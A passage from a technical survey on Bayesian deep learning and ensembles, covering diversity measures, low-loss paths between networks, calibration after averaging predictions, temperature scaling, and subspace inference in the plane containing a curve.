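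Small displacements also preserve the order, so the theorem covers a tube around the curve. The tube's radius can be anything below half the smallest gap between neighbouring biases at the control points, which is 0.2 in this example. No network in the tube has a permuted copy that is also in the tube. The result does not cover rescaling, and the tube may still contain networks that differ slightly in their weights and hardly at all in their predictions.

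Dold and colleagues tested whether sorting matters in practice by training curves with and without it on artificial regression data. Sorting slightly lowered the log-likelihood on held-out data. They reason that if permuted copies had taken up much of the unsorted path, removing them should have improved the results, so the path probably contained few. This evidence is indirect, since sorting could also have made training harder and hidden a gain. More directly, they plotted the predictions along a curve for one of the data sets. The fitted function changed smoothly from one end to the other, and it varied more with 21 control points than with three.

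### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of functional diversity is label disagreement, the fraction of inputs on which two networks choose different classes. Garipov and colleagues found that two independently trained ResNet-164 networks disagreed on 19.97% of the CIFAR-100 test images. This number is hard to interpret without the networks' accuracy, because networks that make more errors can disagree on more images. Two networks that guessed at random among the 100 classes would disagree on about 99% of the images.

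*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) divides a network's disagreement with a reference network by the network's own error rate. For the ResNet-164 networks, which had an error rate of about 21.5%, the normalised disagreement was 0.93.

Label disagreement ignores confidence. Two networks that give "cat" probabilities of 51% and 49% against "dog" count as disagreeing, while two that give it 51% and 99% count as agreeing. Mutual information uses all the probabilities. It is based on entropy, H(p) = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes c are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For M networks with predictions p₁, …, p_M and average prediction p̄, the mutual information is

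MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The table compares two pairs of networks on an input with two possible classes.

| Members' predictions | Average | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs of networks have the same averaged prediction, (0.5, 0.5). In the pair that predicts (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), each network is confident but they favor different classes, which indicates epistemic uncertainty. In the other pair, both networks predict (0.5, 0.5), which indicates that the input is ambiguous, like the smudged digit.

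The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far the members' predictions lie from their average. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c ln(p_c/q_c), and with equal weights it is

JS = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄)

This is the same quantity as the mutual information. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

JS = (1/M) Σₘ Σ_c pₘ,c ln pₘ,c − Σ_c [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ,c] ln p̄_c

The first term is the negative of the members' average entropy. The expression in square brackets is p̄_c, so the rest of the formula is the entropy of the average prediction.

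Fort and colleagues describe their measure as an average Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their printed formula omits the factor 1/M. By that formula, the contradictory pair in the table scores 0.736, and any set of five networks scores five times its mutual information. Their values are therefore not directly comparable with those of Laurent and colleagues, or with those in *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (Dold, Sommer and colleagues, 2026), which includes the factor of 1/2 for a pair. Even with the right factor, the number of networks matters, because the mutual information of M networks can be as high as ln M, which is 0.69 for two networks and 1.61 for five.

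Laurent and colleagues checked whether separate training runs ever arrive at the same function, using a mutual information measure that is lower when two networks' predictions are more alike. They trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 and compared them in pairs on the test images. The values fell in a narrow band around 0.11, with no sign of near-duplicates. Large networks therefore seem not to end up as permuted copies of one another, even though each has an enormous number of such copies. The values varied much more among networks with 392 weights trained on handwritten digits. Some of those pairs had only half the typical mutual information, so small networks are more likely to duplicate one another.

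### Sampling around one solution

Fort and colleagues tested whether approximations built around one trained network sample only variants of a single function, while separate training runs reach different functions. They call each distinct function a "mode", regardless of the weights that produce it. Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10 and three convolutional networks with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%.

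Snapshots from a single training run made similar predictions. Networks from different random starts disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost at right angles. Changing the starting weights produced more disagreement than changing the order of the training data, although both contributed.

They then sampled new networks around a trained solution in four ways:

- Random directions: move away from the solution in a random direction, by various distances.
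- Dropout: apply dropout to the trained solution, at various rates.
- Diagonal Gaussian: fit a Gaussian to the weights from the last steps of training, as in SWAG, but draw every weight independently.
- Low-rank Gaussian: use the same training steps, but vary the weights only along the few directions in which they had changed most.

A sampled network is useful if it disagrees with the original solution without being much less accurate. Fort and colleagues therefore plotted normalised disagreement against accuracy, on what they call the diversity–accuracy plane. Two idealised curves serve as references. Let a* be the accuracy of the original solution, a that of the sampled network and C the number of classes.

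The lower curve describes a network that copies the original's labels but changes each one at random with probability p. It keeps a correct label with probability 1 − p, and changes a wrong label to the correct one with probability p/(C − 1). Its accuracy is therefore

a = a*(1 − p) + (1 − a*)p/(C − 1)

The disagreement is p itself, and solving for it gives

d_low = (C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

The upper curve describes two networks whose errors are unrelated. They disagree when only one of them is right, or when both are wrong in different ways:

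d_high = a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

With ten classes, if the original network is 90% accurate and the sampled network is 85% accurate, the lower curve is at 5.6% disagreement and the upper curve is at 23.3%. (The plots divide both values by the sampled network's error rate of 15%.) A sample that disagrees with the original on 6% of the images therefore disagrees only slightly more than random mistakes would cause it to.

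Independently trained networks disagreed more with the original solution than networks of the same accuracy from any of the four methods. The gap was larger for harder data sets and more powerful networks. Fort and colleagues confirmed this with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

But the disagreement between independently trained networks is still well below the upper curve. For the two ResNet-164 networks of Garipov and colleagues, the formula gives a limit of about 38%, roughly twice the observed 20%. Some images are probably difficult for every network of the same design.

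With the 71% network, averaging ten samples around one solution still improved the predictions. Averaging independently trained networks improved them more, and combining the two worked better than either alone. The difference in diversity was even larger on corrupted images.

Laurent and colleagues found a similar pattern with standard Bayesian approximations. They applied each method to one ResNet-18 and then to ten independently trained ones, and measured accuracy and mutual information on the CIFAR-100 test images.

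| Method | Accuracy, one network | Mutual information, one network | Accuracy, ten networks | Mutual information, ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 74.2% | 0.057 | 79.5% | 0.205 |
| SWAG | 70.9% | 0.024 | 72.8% | 0.065 |
| Variational inference | 57.9% | 0.027 | 66.5% | 0.455 |
| Laplace | 75.1% | 0.276 | 78.9% | 0.441 |
| Deep ensemble | – | – | 79.5% | 0.225 |

Every method produced more disagreement with ten networks than with one. Samples around one solution are usually alike, but the Laplace approximation around a single network had higher mutual information than the whole deep ensemble, with accuracy 4.4 percentage points lower. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set, its mutual information around one network was about 2.0 and its accuracy was only 33%, about half that of dropout or SWAG. This kind of disagreement comes largely from damaged networks, so diversity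 needs to be judged together with accuracy.

Fort and colleagues also tested a form of MCMC that periodically raises the learning rate to move the network away from its current solution, then lowers it to let the network settle into a new one. They ran it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for three cycles of 50 epochs each. Networks from different cycles differed considerably, but significantly less than independently trained ones.

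But more diverse networks don't necessarily approximate the Bayesian model average better. In a comparison by Izmailov and colleagues, MCMC with a cyclical learning rate came closer to HMC than a deep ensemble did.

### Moving along a path

A network's output probabilities vary continuously with its weights, so a path between two networks that predict differently must pass through intermediate predictions. But the networks along the path might only blend the endpoints' predictions, in which case averaging the two endpoints alone would work about as well.

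Garipov and colleagues tested this with two separately trained ResNet-164 networks on CIFAR-100, joined by a path running from t = 0 to t = 1. They averaged the predictions of the endpoint at t = 0 with those of one other network on the path. The test error of this pair began to fall at about t = 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards it was as low as that of an ensemble of the two endpoints. Rescaling alone can't explain this result, because averaging the endpoint with a rescaled copy of itself would have left the error unchanged.

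They then averaged 50 evenly spaced networks from a chain with one bend.

| Networks averaged | Test error |
|---|---|
| Two endpoints | 22.0% |
| 50 networks on the chain | 21.03% |
| Three independently trained networks | 21.01% |

The networks between the endpoints were no better individually, with an average test error of 24.9% along the chain and 24.4% at the endpoints. The chain's improvement of about one percentage point over the endpoint ensemble must therefore come from differences between the networks' predictions, which suggests that the networks along the path are more than blends of the two endpoints. The chain did about as well as three independent networks and stores the same number of weights, but each prediction requires running 50 networks instead of three. The experiment also used only one architecture and data set.

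Fort and colleagues measured the change in predictions directly, using two of their networks with 71% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They took points on the straight line between the two networks and minimised the training loss from each point to get a low-loss path. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the share of predicted labels that matched each endpoint changed substantially. They present this only as an illustration for one pair of networks, but it supports the conclusion Garipov and colleagues drew from ensemble accuracy.

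### Why nearby samples agree

Networks on a low-loss path through a solution make different predictions, while networks sampled around the same solution make similar ones. This is probably because the two procedures search weight space differently. Most long steps in a random direction raise the loss too much before they produce a useful alternative. The Gaussian methods limit this increase by staying within the range of weights that one training run visited late on, when its predictions had already settled. A path covers a long distance, but training bends it around regions of high loss, and it leads to a second network already known to predict differently.

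Lion and colleagues' results suggest that the similarity of nearby samples comes more from the sampling method than from a lack of different functions nearby. They studied ensembles within a single basin, a region where straight lines between networks cross no loss barrier. One method continues a training run at a constant learning rate and saves networks along the way. Another trains a network for a while, makes several copies and finishes training each on the data in a different order. They compared ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks, using the same amount of training for each method.

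| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average single network | 93.0% | 73.4% |
| One continued run, one basin | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| Copies of a partly trained network, one basin | 94.2% | 75.9% |
| Deep ensemble, several basins | 94.4% | 78.2% |

The ensembles from one basin almost matched the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 but fell clearly short on CIFAR-100. Lion and colleagues then closed much of the gap by using distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another, to recreate a deep ensemble inside a single basin. A single basin can therefore contain networks that are both accurate and diverse, but the only method that found them needed networks from other basins to imitate.

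*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) provides further evidence that networks within one region make different predictions. It examined convex hulls, the sets of all weighted averages of several networks' weights, and counted the test cases that every network in a hull labelled correctly. For networks that did not fit the data perfectly, this count was much smaller than the number of cases that a typical network got right. Many predictions could apparently change without raising the loss. However, the count exaggerates the difference between any two networks, because it excludes a case if even one network gets it wrong. If 20 networks each fail on a different 1% of the cases, all 20 are right on 80% of them, although any two networks differ on only 2%.

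## How averaging different predictions changes calibration

When networks disagree, averaging their predictions gives a lower NLL than the networks have on average. The averaged prediction is also usually less confident than the individual predictions, which improves calibration only if the networks were overconfident. Both effects come from the averaging itself, so they apply whether the networks come from a deep ensemble, a posterior sampler or a low-loss path.

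### The gain in likelihood

Suppose M networks give the true class of an image the probabilities q₁, …, q_M. The NLL of network m on this image is −ln qₘ. The function −ln is convex, which means that a straight line between two points on its graph never lies below the graph. Jensen's inequality extends this property to the average of any number of points:

−ln[(1/M) Σₘ qₘ] ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−ln qₘ)

The left side is the NLL of the averaged prediction, and the right side is the average NLL of the members. The inequality holds for every image, so it also holds for a whole test set. The difference between the two sides is the Jensen gap.

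If two networks assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the true class, their NLLs are 0.105 and 0.693, with a mean of 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7, which has an NLL of only 0.357.

The gap is zero when all the networks give the true class the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities spread out. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.41 also average to 0.7, but the gap is 0.094, more than twice as large. The averaged prediction is no better than before, though. Its NLL is still 0.357, and the gap is larger only because the members' mean NLL has risen to 0.451. Rearranging the definition of the gap shows the trade-off:

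NLL of the average = average NLL of the members − Jensen gap

More disagreement about the true class therefore helps only if the gap grows by more than the members' own predictions get worse. The inequality also doesn't guarantee that the average will beat the best member. For example, the network that gave the true class a probability of 0.9 does better alone. This matters less on a low-loss path, where the networks are about equally good.

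### The loss of confidence

Let c be the class with the highest averaged probability. No member can give c a higher probability than it gives its own favourite class, so

p̄_c = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ,c ≤ (1/M) Σₘ max_k pₘ,k

The confidence of the average never exceeds the mean confidence of the members, and it is lower only on inputs where the members choose different labels.

*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) uses this inequality to show that calibrated members can produce a miscalibrated average. Suppose each member is calibrated in the sense that its mean confidence over the test set equals its accuracy. The mean confidence of the averaged prediction is then at most the members' mean accuracy. Averaging usually raises accuracy above that level, so the averaged prediction is usually underconfident.

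Matching overall confidence to overall accuracy is a weak form of calibration, and Wu and Gales note that their bound does not generally carry over to separate confidence groups. For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, derive a sharper result. Let y be 1 if the image shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and let p be the predicted probability of a cat. They define

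D(p) = E[(y − p)² − p(1 − p)]

Here p(1 − p) is the squared error to expect if p is the true probability. The score is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for one whose errors are larger than its confidence implies, and negative for an underconfident one. For the average of two classifiers,

D(average) = ½[D(p₁) + D(p₂)] − ½E[(p₁ − p₂)²]

If both classifiers are calibrated, the first term is zero, so the score of the average is negative unless they always agree. The average of two different calibrated classifiers is therefore always underconfident, by an amount that grows with the square of their disagreement. For any number of classes, *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) likewise concludes that averaging does not generally preserve calibration.

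Averaging calibrated predictions can make them underconfident. Suppose two classifiers label photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. Each is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence, and their errors are independent within each class. They choose the same label on 68% of the photographs, and their average confidence there is still 80%. But the shared label is right 94% of the time, because agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either prediction alone. On the other 32%, the average gives each label a probability of 50%, which is correct.

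| Prediction | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Either classifier alone | 0.500 | 0 |
| Average | 0.429 | 0.096 |
| Average, with 0.8 raised to 0.94 | 0.374 | 0 |

Averaging improves the NLL but worsens calibration. The errors of real networks overlap much more than those in this example, so the effect is usually smaller.

### Recalibrating before or after averaging

The correction in the last row of the table is a form of temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one fitted number T, the temperature. A T above 1 lowers confidence and a T below 1 raises it. (Tempering the posterior is different because it changes how much weight each network gets.) An average of probabilities has no raw scores, but raising each averaged probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect. In the example, T = 0.5 turns 0.8 into 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94 and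 leaves 0.5 unchanged.

In practice, one chooses the T that minimises the NLL on held-out data. Rahaman and Thiery compared choosing T for each network with choosing it for the networks' averaged predictions, using ResNets trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set.

| Prediction | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 0.098 | 1.17 |
| Average of these | 78.4% | 0.059 | 0.782 |
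| Single networks, each rescaled | 70.8% | 0.021 | 1.07 |
| Average of the rescaled networks | 78.4% | 0.132 | 0.859 |
| Average first, then rescale | 78.4% | 0.034 | 0.770 |

The original networks were overconfident, and averaging them reduced the calibration error. Rescaling each network before averaging improved the individual networks' NLL and ECE but worsened both metrics for the average. Wu and Gales's argument explains much of this. Averaging raised accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, so if the individual networks' confidence matched their accuracy, the average had to be underconfident by at least that much.

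Averaging can also worsen calibration without any rescaling. Mixup training blends pairs of images and their labels, which tends to make networks underconfident. When Rahaman and Thiery trained networks with mixup on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the ECE was 0.070 for a single network and 0.139 for an average of 30, but the Brier score improved from 0.463 to 0.431. ECE also rose with SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout after mixup training on the full data sets, for example from 0.033 to 0.055 for SWAG on CIFAR-100. These methods sample around one solution, so the problem can occur even when the averaged networks come from a single training run.

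Whether the temperature is applied before or after averaging matters less than whether it is chosen to calibrate the members or the average. Rahaman and Thiery also applied one shared temperature to all the members before averaging, but chose it to minimise the NLL of the average. This left the members slightly overconfident and the average nearly calibrated, and it worked about as well as rescaling the average afterwards. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, confirm that the two procedures perform similarly. Rescaling afterwards has a small advantage because it cannot change the predicted label.

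Wu and Gales tried a more flexible correction, with a separate temperature for each of six confidence ranges. On CIFAR-100, it gave a Wide ResNet ensemble an ECE of 0.012, compared with 0.018 for a single temperature. But for two of the four network designs, it gave a slightly higher ECE than the single temperature, so the extra flexibility does not reliably improve calibration.

People usually tune settings such as weight decay and the stopping point for one network, then reuse them for every member of an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt instead tuned them for the whole ensemble, on image, graph, tabular and text data. Under joint early stopping, for example, training ends when the NLL of the averaged prediction stops improving, which may be after the individual networks have begun to overfit. Joint tuning generally matched or improved on individual tuning. Its benefits were clearest for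 early stopping and temperature scaling. Joint tuning of weight decay mainly affected calibration, with mixed results.

### Comparing methods fairly

A method can appear to estimate uncertainty well just because its default temperature happens to suit the test data. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020) showed that adjusting the temperature can change which method performs better. On ImageNet, they gave each member of a deep ensemble a differently cropped and flipped copy of the image. This ensemble had a worse log-likelihood than an ordinary deep ensemble at the default temperature, but a better one after they adjusted the temperature of both. On CIFAR-10, much of the advantage of dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation over a single network disappeared after this adjustment.

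They therefore proposed the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood at each method's best temperature. To avoid setting aside training data, they split the test set in half at random, fitted the temperature on one half and scored the other, then swapped the halves. They repeated this five times and averaged the scores.

In their view, expected calibration error (ECE) was not a good substitute, even after rescaling. Its estimates are biased by different amounts for different models. A refined version that covers all classes and puts equal numbers of predictions in each group ranked the methods differently depending on the number of groups.

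Differences in log-likelihood are hard to interpret across data sets, so Ashukha and colleagues also expressed each method's performance as a number of independently trained networks. A method's deep-ensemble-equivalent score at k samples is the size of the smallest deep ensemble with at least the same calibrated log-likelihood, interpolated between whole numbers. If the method's calibrated log-likelihood is halfway between those of ensembles of three and four networks, its score is 3.5.

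The table gives the scores for a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100. Snapshot ensembling repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate and saves one network at the end of each cycle. Fast geometric ensembling, which Garipov and colleagues developed from their work on low-loss paths, uses much shorter cycles.

| Method | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD with a cyclical learning rate | 2.0 | 13.3 |
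| Snapshot ensemble | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| Fast geometric ensembling | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| SWAG | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Variational inference | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Laplace | 1.3 | 1.5 |

A hundred samples from the Laplace approximation were equivalent to less than two independent networks. Fast geometric ensembling had the highest score with ten samples but gained little from the next ninety. For VGG-16 and two ResNets on both CIFAR data sets, 100 of its samples were equivalent to between 2.9 and 5.8 independent networks. Similarly, the 50 networks in the chain of Garipov and colleagues matched the test error of about three independent ones.

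The score measures efficiency at prediction time, when each sample requires one run of a network. It does not measure training efficiency, where the ranking can reverse. On the CIFAR data sets, the methods that save networks during one long run typically needed two to five times fewer training epochs to match deep ensembles, but could need up to 25 times as much computation to make predictions. The score also depends on how good the reference ensemble is. With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, about 70 snapshots matched 100 independent networks, which Ashukha and colleagues take as a sign that the independent networks had not trained for long enough.

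### Is more disagreement better?

Averaging changes calibration only if the predictions differ. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri et al., 2026) examines an ensemble method whose members make nearly identical predictions. All members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member multiplies it entry by entry by its own matrix, built from two vectors. This saves a lot of memory but limits how much the members can differ. The table compares methods using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with disagreement measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence.

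| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.237 | 0.034 | – |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.230 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.022 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.152 | 0.007 | 0.037 |

Methods with more disagreement had lower NLL and ECE, and BatchEnsemble barely differed from a single network. None of the scores include temperature scaling, so some of the differences might disappear with a better temperature. Zamyatin and colleagues also note that BatchEnsemble's inventors reported better results with larger networks and longer training.

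It does not follow that pushing members further apart would help. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this on 574 ensembles of image classifiers, most with four members. They trained the members together and added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement. One of their four versions uses the Jensen gap itself:

loss = average loss of the members + γ × Jensen gap

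Setting γ = 0 gives ordinary training of separate networks, a negative γ encourages disagreement, and a positive γ discourages it. The other versions use the variance of the true-class probabilities or one of two forms of Jensen–Shannon divergence. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, an early image classifier, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11 and Wide ResNet-28-10.

The next table shows how often each intervention changed test accuracy by more than two standard errors from that of an ordinary ensemble.

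| Intervention | Networks | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage disagreement | Small (85 ensembles) | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Encourage disagreement | Large (134) | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Discourage disagreement | Small (82) | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Discourage disagreement | Large (155) | 26% | 50% | 24% |

Encouraging disagreement helped most small networks (78%, although the paper's main text gives 73%) and harmed most large ones. The results for small networks depended on the method. Rewarding variance helped in all 20 cases, while one of the Jensen–Shannon versions harmed about as often as it helped. NLL, Brier score and ECE followed the same general pattern as accuracy. On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks reached 71.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% at γ = −0.5 and 70.2% at γ = −0.9.

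Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the large share of predictions that are already confident and correct. Suppose four networks each give the true class a probability of 0.99. No probability can exceed 1, so the networks can disagree noticeably only if at least one becomes less confident in the correct answer. If one drops to 0.59, the Jensen gap grows from 0 to 0.023, but the members' average NLL rises by 0.129. The NLL of the averaged prediction therefore rises from 0.010 to 0.117.

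This would not matter if training increased disagreement only on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but those test images can't be identified during training. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble had correctly classified most of the images on which encouraging disagreement produced the most disagreement. The same was true of small networks, but they have more to gain because they make more errors and are less often confident.

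Two further experiments fit this explanation. A network that predicts a number can err in either direction, so if the true value is 10, two members that predict 8 and 12 average to the correct answer. When Abe and colleagues trained large networks with squared error, which treats the outputs as numbers instead of probabilities, encouraging disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. Label smoothing, which trains classifiers to be less confident, reduced the harm from encouraging disagreement but did not remove it. The reason discouraging disagreement is so often harmless in large networks is less clear. Abe and colleagues suggest that it may have a similar effect to using a larger network, whose predictions vary less between training runs, but they did not test this.

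Ensemble members can also be made to disagree without making any of them worse, for example by combining different network designs. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,050 such mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks of similar quality. When the members were equally good, mixed ensembles did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. But choosing better members helped much more than choosing more varied ones, and the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though these made very similar predictions.

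A more recent experiment suggests that an intermediate amount of disagreement works best. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) studies ensembles whose disagreement can be adjusted with a single setting. For a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, an intermediate setting gave the best combination of accuracy and calibration. The experiment used three random seeds and one network design, so the exact best setting will probably differ for other models.

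These results weaken the case for preferring one low-loss path to another only because its networks disagree more. They are not direct evidence against averaging along such a path. The usual path training minimises the loss at every point and does not reward disagreement, so it does not push networks away from predictions that are already correct.

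## Bayesian inference in the plane that contains a path

A low-loss path supplies networks to average, but it doesn't determine how much each one should count in the average. Bayes' rule does, but sampling the posterior over millions of weights is impractical. For a network with d weights, the number of likelihood evaluations per independent sample grows as d² for the simplest MCMC methods and as d^(5/4) for HMC. In *Subspace Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, Izmailov, Maddox and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by sampling only within a subspace, a flat slice of weight space that has few dimensions but contains many good networks. One of their subspaces is the plane that contains a path with one bend.

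### Coordinates and prior

Every network in the subspace has weights

w = ŵ + Pz

Here ŵ is a fixed set of weights, each column of P is a fixed direction in weight space, and z lists how far to move in each direction. Only z is unknown. In the plane of a curve φ between two trained networks w₁ and w₂, z has two entries, and the origin and the two directions are

ŵ = (w₁ + w₂)/2

v₁ = (w₁ − ŵ)/‖w₁ − ŵ‖

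v₂ = (φ(½) − ŵ)/‖φ(½) − ŵ‖

The origin is the midpoint of the straight line between the two networks. From there, v₁ points to one of the networks and v₂ points to the midpoint of the curve.

The whole path lies in this plane. For a quadratic Bézier curve with bend θ, let a be the distance from ŵ to w₁ and h the distance from ŵ to θ. Substituting into the formula for the curve gives

φ(t) = ŵ + (1 − 2t)a v₁ + 2t(1 − t)h v₂

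If the two networks are 50 apart and the bend is 20 from the origin, the path arches from (25, 0) through (0, 10) to (−25, 0), with the loss barrier underneath.

The prior on z is a wide Gaussian centred on zero. This is a natural choice in the other subspaces that Izmailov and colleagues tried, where the origin is a well-trained network. In the curve plane, the origin is halfway along the straight line, where the loss is usually high, so the prior is densest around poor networks and only the likelihood keeps the samples away from them.

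Izmailov and colleagues stress that restricting the weights to a plane creates a different model, with two parameters instead of millions, rather than a new description of the original network. A plane has no volume in the full weight space, so the original posterior gives it a probability of zero. Sampling in the plane gives the posterior of the two-parameter model, which need not resemble the full posterior.

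### Sampling the plane

The sampler, elliptical slice sampling, needs a Gaussian prior but no gradients and no step size. Starting from a current point z, it works as follows:

1. Draw a second point ν from the prior.
2. Draw a random number u between 0 and 1, and set a threshold at ln p(D|z) + ln u.
3. Draw a random angle α and compute z′ = z cos α + ν sin α, which lies on an ellipse through z and ν.
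4. Run the training data through the network with weights ŵ + Pz′. If its log-likelihood is above the threshold, move to z′.
5. Otherwise, narrow the range of angles towards zero, where z′ equals z, and try again from step 3.

If z and ν are independent draws from the Gaussian prior with variance σ², then the point z′ on the ellipse has variance σ²(cos²α + sin²α) = σ², so it is also a draw from the prior. The sampler therefore only has to check the likelihood. A single move can also jump from one arm of the arch to the other without passing through the networks in between.

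Each sampled z gives a set of network weights, and the prediction is the plain average of the predictions from all the samples. The posterior determines how often the sampler visits each region, so the samples need no further weighting.

The path is used only to choose the plane. Samples can land anywhere in the plane where the likelihood is high enough, including beside the path and beyond its ends, but they cannot leave the plane. A later method by Dold and colleagues instead samples from a tunnel around the path, using a prior designed for that shape.

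Izmailov and colleagues also tried variational inference in the plane, using a small artificial regression problem. It requires little computation in two dimensions, but it could not fit the curved posterior. The simpler version uses an independent Gaussian for each coordinate. A Gaussian wide enough to cover both ends of an arch puts much of its probability on the barrier between them. This makes the Kullback–Leibler divergence that variational inference minimises large, because the posterior almost rules out the weights there. A narrower Gaussian keeps the divergence smaller by covering only part of the arch.

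The other version, RealNVP, uses an invertible neural network to bend a Gaussian into more complicated shapes. It could in principle represent an arch but gave a poor fit. Izmailov and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that such networks do not easily learn curved distributions when trained with the variational objective.

### Results on familiar data

The main comparison uses PreResNet-164, a residual network, on CIFAR-100. The starting networks come from stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which continues training at a high learning rate and averages the weights it visits into a single network. Izmailov and colleagues compared three subspaces:

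- Random subspace: start from an SWA network and move in random directions.
- Trajectory subspace: start from the same kind of network, but use the directions in which the weights varied most during the last part of training. Principal component analysis finds these directions.
- Curve plane: connect two independently trained SWA networks with a curve and use the plane that contains it.

The table also includes three single-run baselines from the same paper.

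| Method | Accuracy | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| One SWA network | 80.2% | 0.737 |
| SWAG | 79.9% | 0.708 |
| Random subspace | 80.2% | 0.686 |
| One SWA network, temperature-scaled | 80.2% | 0.677 |
| Trajectory subspace | 80.5% | 0.665 |
| Curve plane | 81.6% | 0.649 |

The curve plane had the best accuracy and NLL. Its accuracy was one percentage point higher than the trajectory subspace's, a difference several times the variation between the three runs. Its 0.016 lead in NLL is less certain because the standard deviation for the curve plane was 0.010.

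Temperature scaling, which does not require a subspace, achieved much of the same improvement in NLL. It lowered the NLL of a single network from 0.737 to 0.677, about two thirds of the way to the curve plane's NLL. The random subspace did worse than this. The table has no temperature-scaled result for the curve plane, so its advantage in NLL after the same correction is unknown. The gain in accuracy is better evidence that the plane contains usefully different networks, since temperature scaling cannot change a single network's predicted labels.

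The ranking of the other two subspaces is less certain because Izmailov and colleagues list an NLL of 0.686 for the random subspace in one table and for the trajectory subspace in another. They also give the dimension of these subspaces as five in the text and ten in a caption.

### What would an ensemble of equal cost score?

Constructing the curve plane requires training two networks and then the curve, which takes about three times the computation of training one network. The trajectory subspace requires little computation beyond a single training run. For a network with 36 million weights, finding the main directions took four minutes on a laptop, compared with about eight hours of training on a graphics processor. Sampling adds computation in every subspace, because each trial point requires a pass over the training data.

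A fair comparison for the curve plane is therefore an ensemble of three independently trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues include neither this ensemble nor the average of the two endpoints. The endpoint average would show how much of the gain comes from sampling the plane and how much from having a second network.

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2019), which introduced SWAG, allows a rough comparison. It reports an NLL of 0.618 for three independently trained SWAG models with the same architecture and data. This is clearly better than the curve plane's 0.649, with similar training compute. The two papers share several authors, and the later one follows the earlier one's experimental setup, so the results should be fairly comparable.

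Ashukha and colleagues report an accuracy of 78.6% for one PreResNet-164 and 82.5% for a plain ensemble of five. They trained their networks differently and did not list a result for three, so the curve plane's 81.6% could be above or below the accuracy of a plain ensemble that takes the same computation. Based on the available numbers, the plane improves on a single network but probably not on independent networks trained with the same total computation.

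Izmailov and colleagues used the trajectory subspace, which takes less computation, for the rest of their image experiments. Elliptical slice sampling in this subspace gave a lower NLL than a single temperature-scaled network in four of six combinations of architecture and data set. The subspace also worked well on some regression tasks. On the elevators data set, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true values contained 94.4%, compared with 85.7% for a single network. On the skillcraft data set, it did not improve log-likelihood. These results support sampling in a small subspace but provide little evidence about low-loss paths. The numerical evidence for the curve plane is limited to one architecture on one data set.

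### The weighting problem

None of these results use the ordinary posterior. Izmailov and colleagues sample a tempered posterior, which weakens the influence of the training data:

p_T(z|D) ∝ p(D|z)^(1/T) p(z)

T = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. As T grows, the tempered posterior approaches the prior. (This is not the T of temperature scaling.)

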